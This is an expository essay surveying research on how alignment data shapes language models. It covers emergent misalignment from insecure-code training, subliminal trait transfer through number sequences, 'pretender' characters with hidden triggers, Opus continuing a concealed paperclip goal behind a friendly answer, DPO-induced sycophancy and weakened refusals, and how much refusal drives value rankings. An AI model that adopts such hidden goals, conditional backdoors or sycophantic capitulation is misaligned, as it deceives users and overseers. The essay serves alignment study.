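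In one of their own experiments, Marks and colleagues found a change that conditioning alone would not predict. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user is about to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the Assistant will work out a probability with dice, and if it lands tails, the Assistant will write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The next word is part of the user's turn. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It leaned towards the Assistant's preferred task across many variants, while its base model typically stayed near 50%. Learning more about the Assistant's character gives no reason to expect a coin to land in its favour. Marks and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the Assistant's traits leak into other text the model writes. Under each explanation, post-training did more than select the character who speaks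 in the assistant's turn.

### Emergent misalignment

The main evidence for mode selection comes from deliberately training models on bad behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with code that contained a security hole. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the assistant never warned them. After this training the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

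*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts the experiment's two control datasets, which are the most informative part of the design. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gave the same insecure code, but the users had explicitly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned on the standard questions. The second control is hard to explain on the format view, because its responses match those in the harmful dataset word for word. But a different kind of person would write them. Someone who secretly adds a vulnerability to a stranger's program is probably malicious or reckless, while someone who gives one to a teacher on request is being helpful.

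Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect outside code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. Training on incorrect answers in any field produced broad misalignment, and training on correct ones did not. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where a grader rewarded bad answers with only a number. Wang and colleagues argue that so little information could hardly specify a misaligned character in detail, so the training probably drew on a representation the model already had.

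To find that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text. They compared the model before and after the harmful training, searching for features that had become more active, and narrowed 2.1 million features to ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several others responded to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. Reasoning models trained on bad answers sometimes named an alternative character in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona".

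Later work traced these features back to pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening single features in aligned models. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for personality traits form early in pretraining, and that vectors taken from early versions of a base model still steer the finished assistant. It describes post-training as changing only how strongly a trait is expressed (post-training "only tunes its volume"). These results are good evidence that the villainous character came from pretraining and that the insecure code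 only brought it out.

### How quickly the effect reverses

If training only changed which character was the default, a small amount of contrary data should change it back. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5%. So a dataset one-fiftieth the size of the original removed most of the misalignment, even when it covered a different subject.

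The reversal was less complete than those figures suggest. Wang and colleagues note that the model repaired with health advice wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The health advice mostly stopped the bad behaviour from spreading but did less to reduce the behaviour itself.

Dubiński and colleagues found further traces of misalignment by making the test questions resemble the harmful training data. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. It gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was about ten times as high, though still only 0.41%. Much more misalignment remained when they mixed good and bad data from the start. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under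 the coding prompt, and less than 0.4% of the time without it. They trained another model on recipes, one-fifth of which were poisonous fish recipes. It behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The formula explains why good conversations can't remove this kind of behaviour. They are strong evidence against a character who is malicious everywhere, but a character who is always decent and one who is decent except around code are equally likely to produce them, so the likelihood ratio between those two is 1. Only good behaviour in coding contexts can separate them, which fits Wang and colleagues' success with secure code.

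It's less clear that the second character already existed in the pretraining text. Few writers have probably described a cook who poisons only fish and is also wicked on boats. Training could equally have built the "conditional personas" that Dubiński and colleagues describe, by attaching an existing villain to a new trigger. Some of the triggers also seem to work through wording more than meaning. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, under a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models nearly always gave their name as Hitler with that prompt, and almost never did without a system prompt. Many also did so under the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters", although anyone inferring who was speaking would take that instruction as evidence against Hitler.

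### Fading with distance

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that harmful training switches a model to an evil character. They trained several open models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial and sports advice, then tested them on 822 questions that real users had asked chatbots. For each question, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average activity on the training prompts. The further away a question was, the less evil the trained model's answer tended to be. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models before the harmful training.

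A model that had simply become a villain should give harmful answers wherever a question allows them. Li and colleagues tested this on models that had not been trained on insecure code, by telling them to act evil or showing them eight examples of evil answers. These models also gave harmful responses, but the harm did not consistently fade with distance. The average correlations between harm and distance were −0.08 and +0.43, compared with −0.75 for models trained on insecure code and tested on the same questions.

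The format of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues kept the content but rewrote bad advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. The internal direction associated with misalignment varied between models. Two Olmo models trained on medical and financial advice had similar directions (a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but the medical direction was almost unrelated to the one from insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.48% to 15.28%.

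These correlations overstate how well distance predicts any single answer. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time and reported the result from each model's best layer. The language model's scores for the answers also agreed only moderately with human ratings. For three of the four datasets, nearby questions were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful reply. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, predicted alignment scores from models' activity before the harmful training and explained between 22% and 52% of the variation, which leaves much of it to other factors.

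A supporter of mode selection can accept the fading and say that the data selects a character for a region of situations. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that there are several characters, since different datasets activated different mixtures of their ten features. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the view less useful for predicting how the model will act in situations the data left out. If the character appears only to the extent that a new situation resembles the old ones, the developer also has to know which situations the model treats as similar. If good behaviour fades in the same way, a model trained on landlord letters would be most honest with other letters, and less reliably honest when asked to write software that misleads a company's customers.

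### Traits hidden in number sequences

Subliminal learning is a harder case for the view, because the training data contains no visible sign of the trait it passes on. In the design that Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025, researchers give a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune a student model on the rest without the system prompt. The student becomes more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

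A teacher model can pass a love of cats to a student through numbers such as "412, 533, 654", in which no reader could detect it, and this seems to depend on the network itself. Cloud and colleagues found that teacher and student must share a base model. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), later studies traced most of the effect to a few positions where teachers with different traits would have written different numbers. Raising the probability of one word can also raise that of an unrelated number, so prompting a model with "087" may make it favour owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal, and compares the teacher to a random network that encodes its bias in an arbitrary pattern only a near-identical network can decode. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that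 training can strengthen a different preference more than the one the teacher had.

The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it in open models using low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA). They varied the rank, which limits how large a change the method can make. In one Qwen model, the preference for wolves was 8.9% before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, it was 9.1% at rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. At rank 32, the preference was only 12.9% when the test left out the standard system prompt that the student had seen in training. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

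One could still call this selection, since a cat-loving copy of the network is slightly more likely to produce the numbers than a neutral copy. But the "mode" would then be specific to one network's weights, and Marks and colleagues' question about what sort of character would write the response would have no useful answer. Bayes' rule also has no term for the rank of an update, which determined here whether the preference appeared at all. Persona selection therefore explains, at best, how models learn from the meaning of their data.

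Reading the alignment data may therefore not reveal everything it transmits. Models write much of that data, and an unwanted trait in the model that writes it might pass in the same way to the model trained on it if the two share a base model. However, Nief and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of transmission is too unstable to have much effect in ordinary training.

### A character that is only pretending

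The blog post *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* argues against the idea that a small set of examples can align a model. Harmful and dishonest people wrote some of the pretraining text, so a base model assigns some probability to characters like them. A few good demonstrations are equally consistent with an honest character and with a dishonest one who behaves well until an opportunity or some other trigger appears.

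Suppose the earlier example also includes a pretender who refuses exactly as the honest professional does but starts out a hundred times less likely. The pretender's initial probability is about one in a million, because the character who writes anything on request dominates. After eight demonstrations, the odds of honest professional to pretender are still 100 to 1, but the character who writes anything on request has almost vanished. The same demonstrations that make the assistant look safe have therefore raised the pretender's probability ten-thousandfold, to about 1%.

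How serious this is depends first on the prior, meaning how probable each character is before alignment training. Most people who behave decently in a thousand ordinary exchanges are not waiting for a signal to stop, but fiction about AI may be less reassuring. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a line about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued with a plan to make paperclips, then gave the user a friendly and harmless answer. They think it very unlikely that post-training rewarded this goal, which is a stock example from stories about AI takeover. They also describe less obvious cases, such as a sincere Assistant in a story whose author intends to corrupt it, or a sleeper agent who doesn't know what will activate it. In those cases the Assistant itself would be honest, and the danger would come from the plot.

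A second reply is that perfect pretence is difficult. If the honest character were even 1% more likely than the pretender to give each demonstrated response, 1,000 demonstrations would multiply the odds in its favour by about 21,000. This helps against a pretender that imitates the honest character imperfectly on the training data, but not against one whose behaviour differs only after a trigger that the data never includes. Dubiński and colleagues' models behaved this way, although nothing suggests that they were concealing an intention.

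Developers could instead change the prior by adding stories about admirable AI systems to the text a model learns from before post-training. Marks and colleagues recommend this, and they describe Claude's constitution as partly an attempt to create a new kind of character for post-training to draw out. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested the approach by including a desired persona from the first step of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of agreement with a constitution, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the advantage appeared only after post-training that tied the assistant to the persona. This fits the selection view well, since a character has to exist before it can be selected, but the scores can't show whether the character was sincere.

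According to the blog post, the objection applies only to simple fine-tuning and prompting, because reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI stop the model from being a pure predictor. That is true of the formula, but the difficulty remains, because a grader who sees only the responses still gives the honest professional and the perfect pretender the same reward. And if the model no longer weighs characters by how common they were in pretraining, the rarity of pretenders is no longer reassuring.

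Looking inside the model may help distinguish characters who write the same words, because their internal activity need not be the same. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and the model's misalignment score was still zero. However, they had found the feature by studying models that already misbehaved, and nobody has a comparable set of models known to be pretending. Using a feature from another model is risky. In Li and colleagues' Olmo experiment, removing a misalignment direction taken from one model made another model worse.

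## The view that alignment data changes values

On the third view, alignment data changes which considerations take priority when a model cannot satisfy all of them. A supporter of this view can accept that the base model already understood honesty, and hold that training changes how much weight honesty gets relative to helpfulness, loyalty or kindness.

Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison tested an early version of the idea in 2021. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on a small values-targeted dataset of examples written to express chosen positions on sensitive topics, and the model's answers moved towards those positions. Researchers have since built larger datasets of this kind and better ways to measure how a dataset changes a model.

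### How researchers measure values

A model may describe its values one way and act another, so researchers often give it requests in which two values call for different responses. A test by Jifan Zhang and colleagues contains tens of thousands of these requests. For each request, Claude Opus 4 wrote 14 sample responses, seven for each value, ranging from strongly opposed to strongly in favour. A grader model compares the tested model's response with these samples and scores it from 0 to 6 on each value. The value with the higher score is counted as the one the response favours.

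A Bradley–Terry model, the kind of formula that ranks chess players from their games, then turns thousands of contests into a ranking. Each value i gets a score sᵢ, chosen so that the formula fits the results as well as possible:

P(i beats j) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ + b)

Here σ is the same logistic function as in DPO, and b accounts for questions whose wording favours one side. When b is zero, a value that scores 1 point higher than another should win 73% of their contests, and one that scores 2 points higher should win 88%.

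A ranking is only useful if it predicts choices that weren't used to fit it. The blog post *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* reports that accuracy on such choices ranged from 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 88.1% for xAI's Grok 4, compared with 50% for guessing. Grok 4 therefore has something close to a fixed order of priorities, at least on these questions. The ranking describes o4-mini's choices less accurately, so a change in it would be weaker evidence of what the model will do.

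### Stances during training

Bhatia and colleagues used a simpler measure, which they repeated throughout training on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They collected 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and sampled five answers to each question. They used GPT-4o to estimate how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic, then averaged these estimates over each topic's questions to get the model's stance.

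Supervised fine-tuning changed models' stances early, and sometimes by a lot. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with most of the rise in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and of a supportive one by 0.15. These shifts matched the stances in the data. Among examples on related topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive, although the makers of both datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions.

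Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with two common preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared DPO with PPO, which uses a separate reward model, and with SimPO, a variant of DPO that does not use the starting model as a reference. They conclude that preference optimisation caused minimal or no change. That is somewhat too strong, since SimPO on UltraFeedback raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27. Most of the shifts were smaller, though. The preferred and rejected responses usually took similar stances and differed in length, tone or style, so the data did little to favour one stance over another.

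To find out whether the data or the methods were responsible, the team had a Qwen model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They labelled the supporting answers as better in one version of the dataset and the opposing answers as better in the other. The table shows how much each method changed the probability of a supporting answer on immigration.

| Method | UltraFeedback pairs | Opposite stances, with support preferred |
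|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 |

Only DPO responded strongly to the wider gap. PPO penalises departures from the starting model, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. SimPO stops training the model towards the preferred response once that response leads by a set margin. Even DPO strengthened a stance more effectively than it reversed one. When the labels favoured opposition, the model moved only part of the way. Preference labels can therefore change a stance, but how much depends on the method and on the stance the model already had from fine-tuning.

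### Olmo 3 from stage to stage

Sun, Conmy and Engels reached a different conclusion about preference optimisation in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* and a longer account of the same work. They studied the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model. Its developer, Ai2, released the training data and the versions of the model saved after each training stage. They used Zhang's test, with the values sorted into 265 groups, to rank the values of the base model and four later versions. The ranking changed substantially during instruction fine-tuning and again during DPO, but much less during the final stage of reinforcement learning.

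The two large changes went in opposite directions. Instruction fine-tuning raised safety-related values, such as suiting a response to the user's age or taking care with people who have suffered trauma. DPO lowered such values and raised others, including luxury and sexual freedom. Yet safety prompts made up about 10% of the DPO data, twice their share of the fine-tuning data, according to the dataset counts in *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's technical report on the model.

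Other tests only partly support the finding that the model became less safe. Ai2 describes experiments by the interpretability company Goodfire in which preference training made Olmo more likely to comply with harmful requests, for instance when the user presented them as fiction. But on the general safety benchmark in *Olmo 3*, the 7B model's score rose only from 89.5 to 89.9 during DPO, while the 32B model's fell from 92.1 to 88.9. The size of the drop evidently depends on which requests a test includes.

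### Why the two studies disagree

This is partly because Ai2 built its preference data so that preferred and rejected responses would contrast. For one large portion, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote every preferred response and one with 0.6 billion wrote every rejected response. For another, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a mixed pool of models, and Ai2 used the worst one as the rejected response. An earlier version, in which mostly strong models wrote the responses, had not improved on Ai2's older preference data. Ai2 wanted better general performance, but its experience resembles Bhatia and colleagues' finding that DPO changes little when the two responses are nearly alike.

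A strong contrast can also transmit traits that nobody chose. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked Olmo factual questions that it answered correctly, then had the user object. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. Yet among roughly 260,000 preference pairs, they found only 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and the preferred response did not wrongly give way in any of them.

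Their explanation starts from the DPO objective. If model C writes every preferred response y and model R every rejected one, the reward that best accounts for the labels is

ln [p_C(y) / p_R(y)]

which is high for whatever C is more likely to write than R. The labels then favour every difference between the two models, including differences that no single pair makes visible. The larger Qwen model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. When Blank and colleagues swapped the two models' roles, Olmo's rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of writer models, the logarithm of the ratio between their rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase. Subliminal learning through number sequences seemed to require a teacher and student with the same base model, but this effect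 passed from Qwen models to Olmo.

The datasets cannot be the whole explanation, because Sun and colleagues also trained Olmo on part of HH-RLHF, one of the datasets that had barely changed models' stances, and Olmo became less safe. The dataset's preferred responses to harmful requests were safer than the rejected ones but much less safe than what Olmo would have written itself. The model's starting point therefore also matters. Olmo had just learned from about 110,000 safety prompts to refuse many requests, and further training could weaken that habit. The models Bhatia and colleagues used had learned from WildChat or Alpaca, which are general collections of conversations and instructions.

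The studies also measured different things. A model can become much more willing to explain how to pick a lock without changing its stance on immigration. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether the responses in each UltraFeedback pair differed clearly on any of 66 values, and reported a difference in 93% of pairs. A high figure is less surprising with 66 chances to find a difference, and the list includes matters such as avoiding padding and admitting uncertainty, on which two responses can easily differ while taking the same side on abortion. UltraFeedback can therefore have a value gap in nearly every pair by this measure and almost none by a measure of stances on issues such as abortion and immigration.

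### One factor behind many values

Many of the 265 ranked values rose and fell together in Olmo, so the ranking does not represent 265 separate quantities. Sun and colleagues found that most of the change during DPO came from the model becoming less likely to refuse. Their method can produce this pattern because, for some values, the sample responses with the top grade were consistently refusals. A model can earn a high score for respecting intellectual property by declining to reproduce a book, and for age-appropriateness by declining to discuss a topic with a child. If it starts refusing less often, its scores on all of these values drop together.

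The researchers gave each value a refusal score, the share of its top-graded sample responses that were refusals, and compared these scores with the value rankings of 12 leading models. Refusal-related values tended to rank high in Claude models and ranked low in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Differences in how often the models refuse could explain much of what looks like a detailed difference in character between them.

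It is hard to check whether a model has learned a specification, because one refusal can count towards several clauses. Refusing to write the landlord letter, for example, can count as honesty, respect for the law and concern for third parties. A developer who saw all three scores rise might think the model had learned three clauses, when it had only become more likely to refuse.

Sun and colleagues tried to remove the problem by generating new questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not refuse, with sample responses that contained no refusals. Changes in values still followed the old refusal scores, though less closely, so a scoring quirk doesn't fully explain the link. Training seems to have changed some broader tendency towards caution, which also affects the help a model gives when it doesn't refuse.

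They also predicted the changes during DPO without doing the training. For each preference pair, they subtracted the model's internal activity on the rejected response from its activity on the preferred one, and measured how far the difference pointed in the direction associated with each value. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741, but they suspect the method was mostly detecting the same general factor. A random 1% of the data gave similar predictions, so the signal was spread throughout the dataset.

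The same doubt applies to the stances that fine-tuning produced. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on WildChat made models neutral because GPT-3.5 often gave neutral, refusal-like answers. A model that imitates those answers will count as neutral on immigration, abortion and many other topics, but it may have learned to avoid giving opinions rather than to weigh the arguments and find them balanced.

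Readiness to refuse settles conflicts between helping a user and avoiding possible harm. In that limited sense it is a value, but it is far cruder than what a specification asks for. The invented clause requires the model to refuse the landlord letter and to help plan a surprise party, and a general shift towards refusing improves the first response but worsens the second. The format view can easily explain such a shift as a broader use of refusals, and mode selection can easily explain it as the selection of a more cautious character.

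The increase in sycophancy is better evidence that training changed Olmo's priorities. In the test, Olmo had to choose between agreeing with the user and keeping a correct answer it had just given, and giving in is not a refusal. Olmo may have become more inclined to treat an objection as evidence, but some objections, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", contained no information about the question. If this was a change of values, Ai2 never specified it.

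Models can also miss a value that the examples do express. The blog post *Do LLMs learn our preferences or just our behaviors* describes an experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues in which every kind option was written formally and every fair option casually. When the researchers reversed the pairing, nine models followed the value only 30% of the time on average and otherwise followed the style. The models chose correctly when told which option stood for which value, so they had not failed to recognise kindness or fairness. The experiment used examples in a prompt, and fine-tuning might work differently, but the same ambiguity arises when every refusal in a dataset opens with a sympathetic sentence.

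### Training one value at a time

If values mostly move together, a developer may not be able to change just one. Liu and colleagues tested this on values from Claude's constitution. Other researchers had already divided the constitution into 211 statements, and Liu and colleagues selected 66 that had a clear opposite and could be tested in a single exchange. One of these, "being honest and considerate toward third parties" while serving the user, is close to the invented clause about the landlord.

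The researchers made separate copies of four base models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from Qwen 3, and trained each copy on one value. In the supervised version, a Qwen model wrote 5,000 demonstrations for each of 66 values. In the DPO version, the researchers searched existing preference datasets for pairs in which one response clearly followed a value better than the other, and found 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values. Before DPO, they fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions, after removing every example relevant to any of the 66 values. This gave the models a similar ability to follow requests without deliberately teaching them any of the values.

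The test consisted of 11,188 scenarios in which two of the values called for different actions. A grader scored how far the model followed each one. Let a be a model's average score on some value before training, from 0 to 1, and a′ its score after training on the same value or another one. The effect G is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and

(a′ − a) / a if it falls.

Suppose a model follows the value of honesty to third parties at a rate of 0.6. If training on a different value raises this rate to 0.7, G is 0.25, because the rate has risen by a quarter of the distance from 0.6 to 1. If the rate falls to 0.3, G is −0.5. Calculating G for each pair of trained and tested values gives a generalisation matrix with 49 rows and 66 columns.

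Training changed the value it targeted, closing on average between 26% and 42% of the remaining distance, depending on the model and method. It also changed the other values. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO, the average effect was 0.33 on the trained value and 0.18 on the others, counting rises and falls alike. Few of the scenarios testing another value also involved the trained one, so direct competition between the two can explain only a little of these wider changes.

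The trained value changed more than the others, which supports the idea that data can change a particular standard. The scenarios measured this change in conflicts, as the strict definition of a value requires. The changes in the other values fit mode selection, since a character's traits come as a bundle, but a general readiness to refuse could also have produced some of them. The 66 values include defaulting to caution in unclear situations, helping with low-risk requests, and supporting legal but risky choices. A model that becomes more cautious overall would score higher on the first and lower on the other two, whichever value the developer meant to teach.

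Models trained by the same method had similar patterns of side effects. Their matrices had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.94, even between Olmo and Qwen. The correlations were only 0.58 to 0.69 between a model trained with DPO and one trained on demonstrations. The pattern therefore depended more on the training method than on which of these models was trained, although the two methods also used different data.

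Training a model on a good value can also have unwelcome side effects. Arora, Schluter and colleagues, in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior*, found that training models on certain values could make them more sycophantic or more addictive to use. Emergent misalignment shows that the effects of harmful data can spread in unexpected ways, and these results show that the effects of unobjectionable data can too.

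### What the wording of a clause can predict

Liu and colleagues found that the similarity between two values' descriptions was almost useless for predicting how much training on one value affected the other. They converted each description into a vector with a standard text-embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together. They then compared the similarity of each pair of descriptions with the measured effect of training on one value and testing the other, and the rank correlation was 0.05. Someone drafting a specification may therefore be unable to tell from the wording which clauses will affect each other most.

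Similarity inside the model predicted the effects of training better. For each value, the researchers had the base model write responses that followed the value and responses that opposed it, then used the model's internal activity on the two sets to find a direction for the value. With the best methods, the similarity between two values' directions had a moderate correlation of 0.45 with how training on one value affected the other, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because a similarity score is the same both ways, while training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty.

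Part of the improvement came from using examples of behaviour instead of descriptions. When Liu and colleagues applied the original text-embedding model to the example responses, its predictions improved substantially, though they were still worse than those based on activity. A short description evidently leaves out much of what a model does when it follows the value.

Wording still has some effect. In the supervised experiments, the model that wrote the demonstrations worked from the description, so a different description would have produced different demonstrations. The descriptions were also only about 10 to 25 words long, while a real specification may add reasons, exceptions and cases. But the result does undermine the practice of judging a clause's wider effects by reading it. Two clauses that both mention honesty may have little influence on each other in training, and a clause about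 honesty could affect how a model handles medical questions.

A set of principles can also read as consistent without producing a model that reliably keeps to it. Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 64 different sets of six values. To test how well each trained model kept to its set, they inserted a response that broke with the set, as if the model had written it, and then a user's request to hear more. Models returned to their trained values more reliably when the six values had similar internal directions (a correlation of 0.43). The correlation between this reliability and the similarity of the values' written descriptions was only 0.12, which could easily be chance.

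A developer could use these methods before training by having the model respond for and against each draft clause and checking which clauses produce similar activity. The prediction is too weak to replace testing after training, and the tests need to include cases where a general tendency to refuse would give the wrong answer. For the invented clause, a developer would have to check that the trained model still helps plan the surprise party and writes a convincing forger in a crime novel.

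## What it means when more demonstrations stop helping

Developers often use a learning curve, which plots a score against the number of training examples, to decide how much data to collect. When the curve flattens, the model may seem to have learned what the data can teach. *SFT-TA* (2025) applies this reasoning to models fine-tuned to find recurring themes in qualitative data. Their win rate rose most between 100 and 300 examples and more slowly after that, so the paper concludes that about 300 examples are enough for stable performance.

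A flat curve shows only that more examples of the same kind, used with the same training method, do not raise that score. The model may still be changing in ways the score doesn't measure, and different examples or another training method might still raise it.

### Formatting and reasoning

The most direct test of early saturation comes from Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on datasets of increasing size, starting at 100 examples. The tasks were school mathematics, coding, instruction following and "multihop" questions, which require combining two facts. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

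P = a × D^(1/b)

For Llama 3 8B on mathematics, a was 19.47 and b was 7.66, so ten times as much data multiplied accuracy by about 1.35. The formula gives an accuracy of 36% at 100 examples, 48% at 1,000 and 62% at 7,500, which is roughly the size of the full dataset. In coding, b was 23.43, so ten times as much data multiplied accuracy by only 1.10, which would be easy to mistake for a plateau. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it would put accuracy in mathematics above 100% at about 280,000 examples.

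To find out what was improving, the team had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Most formatting errors had disappeared by 100 examples, but reasoning errors, and arithmetic errors in mathematics, kept falling as the data grew. For Llama 3 8B, the total number of mistakes correlated slightly better with reasoning errors (r² of 0.98 in mathematics and 0.99 in multihop questions) than with formatting errors (0.93 and 0.83). These correlations add little to the better evidence from the different shapes of the error curves, because they are based on only four versions of the model, and any two quantities that both fall over four points will correlate strongly. The team also looked for reasoning errors only among wrong answers, so the number of reasoning errors tends to fall with the total.

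Preference ratings could have hidden the difference, because they may follow correctness on one task and badly misrepresent it on another. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%, yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's response 84.4% of the time. On multihop questions, GPT-4o favoured the more accurate model by 57% to 20%.

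The researchers also tested whether reasoning practice carried over to new facts, using 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. With the relevant event in the prompt, the base model answered 34% of the multihop questions about these events, and a version fine-tuned on multihop questions about older facts answered 71%. The fine-tuning had taught the model something it could apply to new facts. Part of what it learned may have been a format, since the demonstrations broke each question into smaller ones, and writing out the steps can itself improve the reasoning.

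A defender of the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis can accept all of these results. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* points out that critics assume a model's performance should saturate easily if it already has the capability. But pretraining could supply an ability that the model uses unreliably until it has seen thousands of examples. Even if so, a few hundred demonstrations would not be enough for a developer who needs the model to be reliable.

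### A plateau that hides progress

Two invented curves can reproduce the effect. Suppose that after n demonstrations, a model's format score is 1 − exp(−n/50), and its content error, the share of cases it decides wrongly, is n^(−0.2). For the clause against deceiving third parties, the format might be a courteous refusal that offers an alternative. The model would decide a case wrongly if it helped with a deceptive letter or refused to help with a surprise party.

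| Demonstrations | Format score | Content error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.5% | 39.8% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 32.0% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 25.1% |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 15.8% |

A rater who looks only at format will report a plateau by about 300 demonstrations, but content error keeps falling by 37% with each tenfold increase in data (10^(−0.2) ≈ 0.63). Halving the content error takes 32 times as much data.

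Giving content a small weight in the score hardly helps the rater notice that content is still improving. If format counts for 90% of the score and content for 10%, the score rises from 96.6% at 300 demonstrations to 98.0% at 3,000, while content error falls from 32% to 20%. On a test of 300 prompts, chance alone would typically move each score by about one percentage point, so the rater could easily miss the 1.4-point rise.

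If a developer adds data in equal steps, the results can look flat even with a perfect measure of content. On this curve, going from 9,000 demonstrations to 10,000 lowers the error only from 16.2% to 15.8%. Multiplying the dataset gives a fairer test. LIMA tested a sixteenfold increase, which would cut content error by 43% on the same curve, but its grading scale rewarded layout.

### What reinforcement learning can add

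Later work on reasoning also separates format from content, although less cleanly. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, compared models' token choices position by position. An instruction-tuned model and its base model chose different tokens less often as a response went on, but a reasoning model and smaller non-reasoning models still differed at roughly 30% of positions late in the response. The researchers conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following. Many of the tokens that differed were words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which look stylistic but may determine whether the model checks its work.

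Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested how good demonstrations need to be before reinforcement learning, and whether their form alone is enough. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 base model on eight short addition problems, all with wrong answers, then rewarded it for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Given two attempts at each test problem, the model solved 69.3%. It solved 60.7% when the same reinforcement learning followed thousands of correct, detailed demonstrations, and 35.0% with no demonstrations.

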